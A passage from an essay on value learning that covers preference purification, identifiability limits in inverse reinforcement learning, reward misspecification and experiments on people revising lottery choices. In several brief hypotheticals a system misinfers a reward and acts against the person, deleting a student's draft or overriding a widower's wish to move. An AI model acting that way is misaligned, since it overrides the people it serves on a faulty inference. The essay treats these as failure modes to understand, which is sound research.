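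They think he might. If his reasoning showed that the fruit was better, he would have the self-control to take it. But knowing how healthy and how enjoyable each option is doesn't tell him how to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves that open, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If a rational person had to have a settled preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and there would be little reason to attribute it to the ordinary customer.

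The argument does not cover every inconsistent choice. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity because the tariffs are complicated. Anyone who prefers paying less can rank the tariffs by price, but no such ranking exists for cake and fruit.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, denies that purification needs an inner agent. He describes someone who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that the man would prefer fruit if he were rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that the man may also believe in small pleasures and spontaneity. He weighs everything up in the cafeteria and chooses cake, then weighs everything up again when he sees his waistline in the mirror and wishes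 he had chosen fruit. But if he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted that too. As with meta-preferences, asking him which situation shows his true self won't necessarily help, because his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it.

Lukas Beck offers a fuller defence of purification. He defines a person's purified preferences as those of a version of her whose attitudes fit together rationally and otherwise differ as little as possible from her actual attitudes. This version need not exist inside her, so the psychological objection fails. But there may be several such versions. Suppose someone intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. She can become consistent by switching to fruit or by dropping her intention to stay healthy, and each involves one change.

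Beck breaks such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually benefits them. He can do this because he treats preferences as only one kind of evidence about welfare, so his defence works best for people who think there is a good independent of what anyone wants.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains what goes wrong without such a tiebreaker. She grants that rationality requires consistent and precise preferences, but denies that this implies there is one precise set that a given person ought to have. Someone may waver between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the countryside. Perhaps they ought to settle on one, but neither the theory of rational choice nor their own desires need determine which. Until they settle, what is good for them by their own lights may be indeterminate. Thoma adds that economists who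 resolve this indeterminacy tend to use their own values, for example by assuming that people really want the healthier food.

*Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2022) presents the problem as a conflict between two axioms. Consumer sovereignty ties the preferences that count for a person's welfare to the ones she shows in her behaviour. Normative context-independence requires the preferences that count to stay the same across contexts. If her behaviour varies with context, the two axioms cannot both hold in full. Purification relies on context-independence, which is hard to justify for the people whose choices need purifying. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call this an impossibility result, but they conclude only that there may be no general method for getting from incoherent preferences to true ones. It could still be possible to identify true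 preferences in clear cases like the electricity tariffs.

Infante and colleagues see a legitimate use for some of the same techniques, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She can adjust the answers to fit a model she needs for the decision, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient wanted. The designers of an AI system that fits one reward function to a person's inconsistent choices could likewise use the function without claiming that it reveals what the person wants. But they would then need some other reason for letting the model override the person.

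### What a learner could do

A system could consider all the idealization procedures that seem acceptable and act on whatever they agree about, rather than choose one. Carlsmith expects some agreement even if his ideal selves differ a great deal, since none of the plausible ones would devote his resources to eating bricks. Thoma points to a framework of this kind by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It sets aside choices that rest on a clear mistake, such as a false belief, then ranks one option above another if the person consistently prefers it across contexts, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. Economists have used it to assess the default options in pension plans.

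The amount of agreement depends on which procedures are on the list. A long list will leave little agreement, but a short one gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. Meta-preferences are useful here because they only have to rule procedures out. The widower may not know the best way to reflect, but he may still be sure that it doesn't involve two weeks of calls from an estate agent.

Where the remaining procedures disagree, the system needs another basis for deciding, and the obvious candidate is the person's actual preferences. Suppose some acceptable procedures would lead the widower to stay, others would lead him to move, and he wants to move. Overriding him would interfere with his life without making him better off by any standard that all his ideal selves share. Thoma warns economists against this kind of overcorrection. She describes the alternative of letting other values decide,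 such as health or other people's interests, provided this happens openly and under democratic control. That may be reasonable when a decision mainly affects others, but it is harder to see why a designer's values should decide where a widower lives.

Another objection is that the system should bet that there is a fact about what the widower would want. If there is one, following the best estimate of it benefits him. If there isn't, no choice can be wrong, so he loses nothing. But even then, he may already care very much about living near his daughter, and he would be giving that up for the output of one procedure among many. The bet is more attractive for someone who has no strong feelings yet.

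The case for actual preferences holds only for options that the procedures leave open. Suppose the widower asks instead to sell the house at half its value to a company that will let him stay on as a tenant. The procedures may disagree about whether he should stay or move, but all agree that either would be better than this deal. If the system followed his request because the procedures disagreed about the best option, it would give him something that none of his ideal selves would want. It should first remove the options that all the procedures rank below some available alternative, then use his actual preferences to choose among the rest. Any reason to give him the deal anyway has to come from the authority of his decision, not from indeterminacy.

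Within that limit, actual preferences may decide quite a lot. Indeterminacy differs from indifference, where any small improvement to one option would make it the preferred one. If the widower's desires don't settle how to trade his garden against his grandchildren, a slightly larger balcony on the flat probably won't settle it either. Thoma makes this point about flat sizes, noting that a person's attitudes may leave the comparison open across a whole range of them.

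Here the system is not discounting his idealized preferences because it might be wrong about them, since they provide no further guidance on this question. If instead it simply doesn't know how the fortnight in the flat would turn out, that is ordinary ignorance, and finding out more may be worthwhile. In practice a system may find it hard to tell ignorance from indeterminacy. If it mistakes ignorance for indeterminacy, it will defer to a request that a little more evidence would have shown to be a mistake, and if it makes the opposite error, it will keep looking for an answer that doesn't exist or act as if it had found one.

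Actual preferences can also be indeterminate. The cafeteria director cannot simply give customers the food they would choose anyway, because what they choose depends on how she arranges it. Similarly, when a system asks the widower what he wants, he may give one answer if the question mentions leaving his home of forty years and another if it mentions living near his grandchildren. The system could ask both ways, on different days, and rely on his answer if it stays the same. If it doesn't, he will have to make up his mind, and his decision may not reveal anything that was true beforehand. On Thoma's account, he might settle how much the garden matters to him, which would make his interests more definite. Or he might just pick an answer so that he can get on with his life, which could leave his interests as indeterminate as before.

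## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

A revealed preference is an observer's explanation of someone's behaviour, and it depends on assumptions about how people choose. These assumptions can be as hard to check as a forecast of what the person would want on reflection. A system that is unsure of that forecast may therefore be no safer relying on the person's actual preferences, which it also has to infer.

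### Rewards, planners and policies

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explains a person's behaviour using a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which is the rational or biased process that turns those values into behaviour. Together they produce a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. To infer the reward function from the observed policy, the system has to either assume a planner or infer that too.

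The usual assumption is that people choose noisily, picking better options more often than worse ones. For two options, a and b, the formula is

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here Δ is how much more the person values a than b, and β is how rational they are. At β = 0 they are equally likely to choose either option, and at a very high β they almost always choose the one they value more. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbot developers use the same formula to learn from people's ratings, usually with one fixed β for every rater and every comparison.

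Economists derived this formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the economic version people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but their tastes fluctuate for reasons the observer cannot see. Someone who usually takes cake and occasionally takes fruit is making no mistakes, because he feels like fruit on some days. If the variation is instead noise in his decisions, some of his choices are mistakes. The formula fits the data equally well under both interpretations.

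### Three explanations of the same lunches

Suppose a man picks cake over fruit on 80% of his visits to a cafeteria. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives βΔ = ln 4, or about 1.39. The observer can work out this product but not β and Δ separately. The table gives three explanations that fit equally well. The last one adds a temptation bias, which makes him more likely to choose the cake without making him value it more.

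| Explanation | β | Temptation bias | Δ (cake minus fruit) | What he values more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He likes cake better and usually acts on it | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | Cake |
| He likes fruit better and tends to pick what he likes less | −1 | 0 | −1.39 | Fruit |
| He likes fruit better, but the cake tempts him | 1 | 2.39 | −1 | Fruit |

Watching another thousand lunches would give a more precise estimate of the 80%, but it could not favour any of the three explanations, because they all predict that figure. An observer who reports that the man prefers cake has assumed that β is positive and that temptation plays no part. Almost anyone would grant the first assumption, but the second is much less obvious, since plenty of people would say that temptation affects what they eat for lunch.

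Suppose the observer also watches him in other situations and finds that he takes the fruit whenever the cake is at the back of the counter. That fits the temptation explanation, but he may also love cake and forget about it when he can't see it. To learn anything about his values from the change, the observer has to assume which arrangement of the counter distorts his choice.

### The no-free-lunch theorem and the failure of simplicity

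Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They imagine a system that has a person's entire policy, so it can predict without error what the person would do in any situation. Their first result is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Even if the man in the cafeteria valued only being cold and wet, such a planner would still lead him to the cake.

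If every reward function remains possible, no course of action is safe. A system's regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the one it achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which shows that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

Results like this, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this remedy fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. A short addition to any such program can run the planner on the reward function and so generate the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy, and some absurd explanations are about as simple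 as the policy. In one, the person values nothing and the planner just lists what they do. In another, the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do at every moment.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details of the person's biases that the policy alone does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of those people's behaviour would have to include how strong this effect was and why it was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they offer this as a conjecture, since a precise definition of "sensible" would come close to solving the original problem.

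They did prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of about the same length, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The man who likes fruit and picks what he likes less is an example. So even if the conjecture is false, a preference for short programs can barely distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it cannot get from observation alone. They compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. People must share many such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

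This problem has more practical consequences than the ordinary sceptical point that any data fit infinitely many theories. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a theory that tiny angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but engineers would build the same satellites either way. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, and then no observation will change their relative probability. But a system that serves those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it used. One commenter on the post gives the example of a system that decides people don't really want their morning coffee and drink it because of some limitation. By the same method, it could decide that people really want heroin, since those who try it tend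 to want more, and that not trying it is their mistake.

### Learning the planner

The theorems leave open how strong the assumptions have to be, and several researchers have tried to use weak ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. She presumably underestimated the work, but a system that treats her as noisily rational can't distinguish this from the possibility that she overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the system assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she can spend another night writing.

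Shah and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the planner from data, but they still needed two assumptions. The first was that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. The second was that either people are close to optimal or the system knows what they are trying to achieve in some of the tasks. They tested the method on simulated agents that had known biases and moved around a grid. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the loss of accuracy from using a neural network as the planner.

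*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and develops the option of known goals. It trains a system on behaviour in tasks where people can label the rewards, then uses that system to infer rewards in other tasks. This makes sense for driving, where people agree that hitting an obstacle is bad. For the man in the cafeteria, someone would first have to decide whether cake or fruit is the better lunch for him, or measure his impulsiveness in another task and assume that he is equally impulsive about cake.

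Biases can even help a system infer what someone wants, once it knows what the biases are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards beyond it is larger, so the system can't tell from their behaviour which one they want. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found that uncertainty about the facts can help in a similar way. If an emergency doctor always knew who was having a heart attack, she would treat those patients and no others, whatever her priorities. When she is unsure, the probability at which she starts treating shows how she weighs a missed heart attack against needless treatment. They proved that an observer can sometimes recover this trade-off exactly, even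 if the doctor ignores some of the evidence. The observer must assume that she uses the best rule among those she considers, and must know enough about what those rules might be. Laidlaw and Russell also assume, rather than infer from the data, that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. This is a safe assumption for doctors, and it rules out one who wants her patients to die.

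*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. It models a person whose average shortfall from the best available choice shrinks over time, and one who eventually becomes a noisily rational chooser. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring such a person's preferences and shows that other guarantees are impossible. These models cover beginners' mistakes but not temptations that persist.

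### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

A roughly correct planner is good enough only in some cases. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are safe with the standard planners. They found no safe error for a system that assumes perfect rationality. A system that assumes the noisy-choice formula can have the wrong value for β, as long as it is positive, and still rank all possible policies correctly. It will also still identify the best policy if the person departs from the formula in other ways, provided that in every situation they choose the best action more often than any other. That condition fails for someone who gives in to temptation and chooses cake four times out of five.

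Some planners also have a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes later. This is unrelated to discounting idealized preferences. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a small error in the discount rate to produce only a small error in the inferred reward function. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that any error in the rate, however small, can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

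Suppose, for example, that the system assumes each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. It could then infer that the man receives a bonus of 990,000 for entering the cafeteria and a penalty of 1,000,000 for leaving one step later. The penalty is worth 990,000 on entry, so the two cancel and the lunch data can't rule them out. If the correct multiplier is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980,000 on entry, and each visit appears to be worth an extra 10,000. A system that maximized this reward function would then send him to the cafeteria as often as it could, regardless of whether he liked the food.

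This is a worst case, and a sensible designer could forbid such enormous bonuses. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these failures, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward function, and it adds another assumption about what people value. A more accurate planner would reduce the risk, although *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

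IRL can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that Google researchers used it to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Travellers know a lot about their own routes and few regret choices such as avoiding a hill, so it is much safer to assume that they choose roughly what they want than to assume the same of people in a cafeteria or a casino.

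### Adding other kinds of evidence

If choices are not enough, a system can also use the time people take to make them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) does this by assuming that a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, and does so faster when the options differ more in value. Response times can therefore give information about the size of that difference that the choice alone does not. But a man who grabs the cake at once may love it or be unable to resist it, and his response time would reflect the cake's total attraction, including any temptation.

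The system could also experiment instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a diner remembers 40% of his bad lunches as good. A restaurant that satisfies him half the time will seem to satisfy him 70% of the time, so he will behave exactly like an unbiased diner whose restaurant satisfies him 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can't tell the two diners apart, however many choices it sees.

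They then consider confirmation bias, in which a person plays down the failures of options he already trusts. The observer can test for this by making a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will give up on it, while one with a strong enough bias will carry on. The test doesn't detect every bias, such as that of someone who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure. It also compares two types of person whom the researchers have described in advance, so it doesn't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Running it would also harm the user, because the assistant would have to spoil his lunches deliberately.

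Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to judge whether a rater's choice shows a cognitive bias. Their system lowers β for suspect choices, so they count for less. One example is a well-known puzzle in which most people think that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. In tests where the biased answer won three times out of four, models trained with their method chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the standard way. The method still depends on normative assumptions, which are now in the language model's judgments. Probability theory settles the answer to the Linda puzzle, but judging a slice of cake to be a mistake would require some other standard.

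Some experiments also ask people which of their choices they regret. Formally, the theorem still applies, because speech is behaviour too, and some planner would make the man say "I wish I'd had the fruit" whatever he valued. But his regret is useful evidence if we assume that people are usually sincere and often right about which of their choices were mistakes. That seems more plausible than assuming that everyone who eats cake has judged it best.

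Another possibility is to examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she decides to stay in. Her decision is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, someone could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the program's variables meant what their names suggested.

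Armstrong has since developed this idea into a research agenda. He looks for partial preferences, the comparisons people make in their mental models, such as thinking that it would be better to be rich than poor. Each partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, and each has a strength. A system would collect these preferences, partly by asking simple hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind, and then combine them into one utility function. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, would change how much weight each one gets. If the man thinks "I shouldn't want this" as he reaches for the cake, the system would count both the thought and the action.

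This avoids the theorem because mental models are not behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that he chose to count these comparisons as preferences, which is itself a normative assumption. The agenda is also far from a working method, because nobody can reliably read such comparisons from a brain, and different ways of combining them will give different results. Armstrong hopes that any reasonable way of combining them will at least avoid disasters, which is a lower standard than finding out what a person really wants.

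### What difference remains

Suppose a system has narrowed the explanations of the man's lunches to two: he likes cake, with a probability of 40%, or he is tempted by it, with a probability of 60%. Fruit is then 60% likely to be what he would want on reflection, and cake is only 40% likely to be what he values more. The system might still discount fruit as uncertain and fall back on his revealed preference for cake because that preference is certain. It would then be counting its doubt about the planner against fruit but not against cake, although the doubt applies equally to both.

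An observer could avoid this by using "prefers" to mean only "usually chooses". The preference for cake would then be as certain as the lunch records, but it would only summarize what he does. It would give the system no more reason to buy him cake than a record of his typing errors would give it to misspell his emails.

Idealized preferences are still more uncertain in other ways. Besides a planner, the system needs an idealization procedure and a prediction of where it would lead, and there may be no single correct answer. These doubts can justify an evidential discount, and their size depends on how far the idealization goes. Removing only the pull of a cake on display adds little to the doubt about the planner, while predicting what the man would eat after ten years of studying nutrition and philosophy adds a great deal.

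If the man says "fruit, please", the system can tell what he has asked for without a theory of his values. It still has to interpret him, but a clear request usually leaves little room for error. The uncertainty returns if the system treats the request as evidence of what he values, since he might be asking for fruit only because his doctor is standing behind him. Someone who thinks his request should count as his decision, and not merely as evidence, can leave open what he values.

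## What people do when they reconsider their choices

A system can sometimes find out what someone would want on reflection, rather than guess, by pointing out a possible mistake and seeing whether the person changes their mind. Economists have run many experiments of this kind, mostly with lotteries. Each is a very small idealization, in which people see more clearly what they have chosen and can choose again.

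The experiments rely on choice axioms, rules that many economists think rational choices should follow. One is transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People often break these rules. Some do so by mistake and would correct their choices if they noticed, while others may have a reason that the rule doesn't account for.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to tell the two apart with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They explained six axioms with simple diagrams and asked participants whether, for each axiom, they wanted a choice made for them according to that axiom or would rather choose for themselves. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, picked because people tend to break the axioms on them. At the end, participants saw every conflict between an axiom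 they had chosen and their lottery choices. They could drop the axiom, change the lottery choices, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, about 85% of participants chose each axiom as a rule they wanted to follow. The study also offered the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 11% chose those, so participants were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown. But those who chose an axiom did not follow it more often. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not chosen it, and the difference may be due to chance.

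Participants' lottery choices conflicted with axioms in 468 cases. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards. The table gives an example of each axiom and shows how much the results varied.

| Axiom | Example | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
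| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Someone who prefers a sure $10 to a coin toss for $22 should make the same choice when it comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7 should still pick it when the $7 lottery is gone | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers a sure $9 to a 70% chance of $14 (otherwise $3), and prefers that to a 40% chance of $24 (otherwise $5), should prefer the sure $9 to the last lottery | 66% | 5% | 17% |
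| Branch independence | Two lotteries pay the same if a coin lands tails and differ only on heads. Raising the tails payment in both from $5 to $20 should not change which one someone prefers | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Someone who prefers a sure $23 to an 80% chance of $30 should prefer a 20% chance of $23 to a 16% chance of $30 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| First-order stochastic dominance | Everyone should prefer a 20% chance of $30 plus a 42% chance of $9 to a 20% chance of $30 plus a 38% chance of $9 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

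In the example for independence, the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with every probability divided by five. Many people choose the sure $23 in the first pair but the 16% chance of $30 in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and it is one of the Allais-type patterns that made choices harder to predict in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

Participants left about half of their conflicts with dominance unresolved, which is odd because it was the most popular axiom, chosen by 90% of them, and it is hard to think of an objection to better odds of winning more money. They may not have understood how their choices broke the rule, even with an explanation on the screen, or they may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. So when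 people keep a choice after being asked to reconsider it, they do not necessarily endorse it.

A revision isn't always good evidence either. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran the part about independence again, online, with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts, but those who had chosen the reversed axiom changed their choices to fit that one just as often. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If the revisions came from careful thought, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps some people found the choices difficult and were glad to let a rule decide.

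### The same people a few weeks later

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) avoided stating the axioms. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary investments for retirement and presented the same choice in several forms. For example, an investment might pay off only if two events happened, each with a 50% chance, while another form of the same choice just gave it a 25% chance of paying off. When a student chose differently in the two forms, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students who said it didn't could change either choice, both or neither.

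The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They made 46% of their inconsistent pairs of choices consistent. The researchers also asked about pairs that were already consistent, and students changed those only 2% of the time, so being asked was not enough to make them change. Inconsistencies fell from 22% of those possible at the start of the first session to 8% at the end of the second. Intransitive choices fell from 38% to 5%. The researchers admit that their wording may have nudged students towards consistency, since it described them as choosing one option in one question "but" the other in another.

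One kind of inconsistency did not become rarer. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe one. According to the axiom, the rejected investment should make no difference because it is no longer available. Students broke it 14% of the time both before and after reconsidering. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that what people have given up may really matter to some of them.

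When students revised a choice, the researchers asked why. The most common answer, at 46%, was "I made a mistake when I first chose". Another 38% picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms because, in their view, thinking had helped the students understand their preferences. But the second answer could also mean that the questions had given the students new preferences. In that case, the revised choice would still be what they wanted after reflection, but it would not show that their first choice had been a mistake.

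The second session also shows how repeatable this kind of idealization is. Among students who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, 72.5% of initial choices and 77.7% of revised choices matched across the sessions. A system that ignored the revised choices because they were noisy and relied on the initial ones instead would therefore be using noisier evidence. This comparison only covers people who actually reconsidered, and a system's prediction of what they would say could be much less reliable than either set of choices.

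Reconsidering seems mostly to have reduced random error in the students' choices. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model that separates each student's attitude to risk from random error, and estimated that the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. They found no clear change in the average attitude to risk, but the students were already willing to take risks at the start, so they may have had little room to become bolder.

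### Breaking a rule on purpose

Both experiments may have made the axioms look too good. Benjamin and colleagues argue that a simple rule can be seductive in the abstract, and that nothing in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment reminded people why they might want to break it. In older studies that gave arguments on both sides, participants often found the arguments against the independence axiom more persuasive.

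Humphrey and Kruse returned to that approach, using real money and a larger sample to repeat a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky that had only 29 participants and imaginary payments. They tested the sure-thing principle, an axiom closely related to branch independence, under which people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they choose. They presented arguments about the particular choices people had made and then let them revise. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often kept the choices that broke the axiom. An earlier version of the paper (2024) adds that in both experiments people systematically violated the principle after reading the arguments but not before, so more reflection had moved them away from it.

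In that earlier version, published by the economics research network CESifo, Herweg and colleagues ask whether people who break the axioms would want to delegate their choices to someone who decides rationally. They changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design and ran it with 237 people at the University of Bonn. They tested four of the axioms and left out the reversed ones, which could have made the real ones look sensible by comparison. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. At the end, everyone reviewed all their choices related to each axiom together, whether or not they had broken it.

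They also used lotteries in which regret gives people a reason to break the axioms. One question has the same odds as the dominance example in the table, with prizes in euros. The computer draws a number from 1 to 100, which determines what both lotteries pay. If it is above 80, the lottery with the better odds pays nothing and the other pays €30. Someone who picks the better odds can therefore miss out on €30, while someone who picks the worse odds can miss out on €21 at most. A person who hates regret might reasonably accept slightly worse odds to avoid the chance of missing out on €30.

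Fewer people wanted the axioms this time. On average 61% chose each one, from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and had changed their choices to fit it. They called it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and was still breaking it. Of the 948 cases (four axioms for each of 237 people), 59% involved no violation and 16% were unclear. Of the remaining 25%, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the only axiom for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

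These figures depend heavily on which participants the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who chose an axiom at the start, which leaves out those most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. For transitivity, it fell from 73% to 43%.

Their wider definition has a problem too. Someone who never wanted the axiom, got bored and changed nothing at the end would count as having broken it intentionally. In 29% of the intentional cases, participants had changed their minds about the axiom, so some were clearly paying attention. The rest had kept their original answer, and it is hard to know how many had reconsidered it.

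Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the axioms, but found evidence only for that axiom and transitivity that people see their violations as mistakes. They suggest that the other axioms may be too complicated for people to recognize a violation even when someone points it out. This could explain the odd result for dominance, but it seems less likely to explain the result for consistency, which is very simple. The original experiment had only seven conflicts with the reversed version of consistency, so there may have been too little data for a comparison.

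### Which choices count as evidence

An AI system or a policymaker still has to decide what to do with choices that look flawed. Bernheim and Rangel's framework relies on people's consistent choices. It starts by defining a welfare-relevant domain, which is the set of choices an analyst accepts as evidence of what the person values after leaving out those that seem to rest on mistakes. The domain therefore depends on the analyst's tests for mistakes.

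*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) examines three such tests. It calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of what the chooser cares about and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. A busy person who picks the first decent phone contract may be right not to spend an evening comparing contracts, but a helper with unlimited patience could still find her a better one.

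A choice can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options or because they fail to pick the best one by their own criteria. In principle their criteria could also be wrong, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show this. They give the example of people who supposedly care too little about their health when they buy sugary drinks. An analyst might show that the buyers don't know the risks or have never thought about them. But if a buyer understands all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further fact would prove her wrong. On this approach, the man in the cafeteria gives good evidence of what he values when he chooses cake, because he knows all about cake and fruit and thinks the cake is worth the harm to his health.

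Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to exclude a sound choice (a false positive) than to miss a flawed one (a false negative). Failing a test is a reason to exclude a choice, but passing one doesn't prove the choice is sound, so an analyst can use several tests. A flawed choice that passes one test may fail another, but more tests won't restore a sound choice that was wrongly excluded. Bernheim and colleagues also appeal to the liberal principle that overruling someone's free choice requires strong proof.

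The argument about combining tests assumes that other reliable tests exist. If they don't, the flawed choices stay in the domain, and a system that learns from them will treat some mistakes as values.

### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues ran several experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. In the main one, 999 people each made 20 choices. Some were between a fixed sum and a chance of $30, such as $14 or a 50% chance. The fixed sum was $1 above the lottery's average payment in about half of these choices and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about the average would have taken it about half the time. People took it about three-quarters of the time. They also showed the common ratio effect, becoming less cautious when the odds of winning were lower.

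Economists disagree about whether this caution over small sums is a preference or a mistake. A helper who thinks it is a mistake will take more risks on people's behalf than they would take themselves.

One test checked whether participants understood their options by asking them to fill in a table with each coloured ticket's prize and chance of being drawn. They got 11% of the lottery tables wrong, but misunderstanding did not explain their caution, since they took the fixed sum more often when they had filled in the table correctly (75% of the time) than when they had not (67%).

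To measure how many errors this test misses, the researchers added choices with a right answer. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula such as 0.5 × $30. There was no risk, so anyone who chose the smaller amount had made an error. The test missed about a quarter of these errors, and it probably misses a larger share with real lotteries, where people can make mistakes other than in multiplication.

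Another test is to ask people how confident they are in each choice, from 0 to 100. Participants picked the safer option in only 43% of the lottery choices they rated below 50, compared with 78% of the others. An analyst who excluded the low-confidence choices would conclude that people's real preferences are even more cautious than their overall behaviour.

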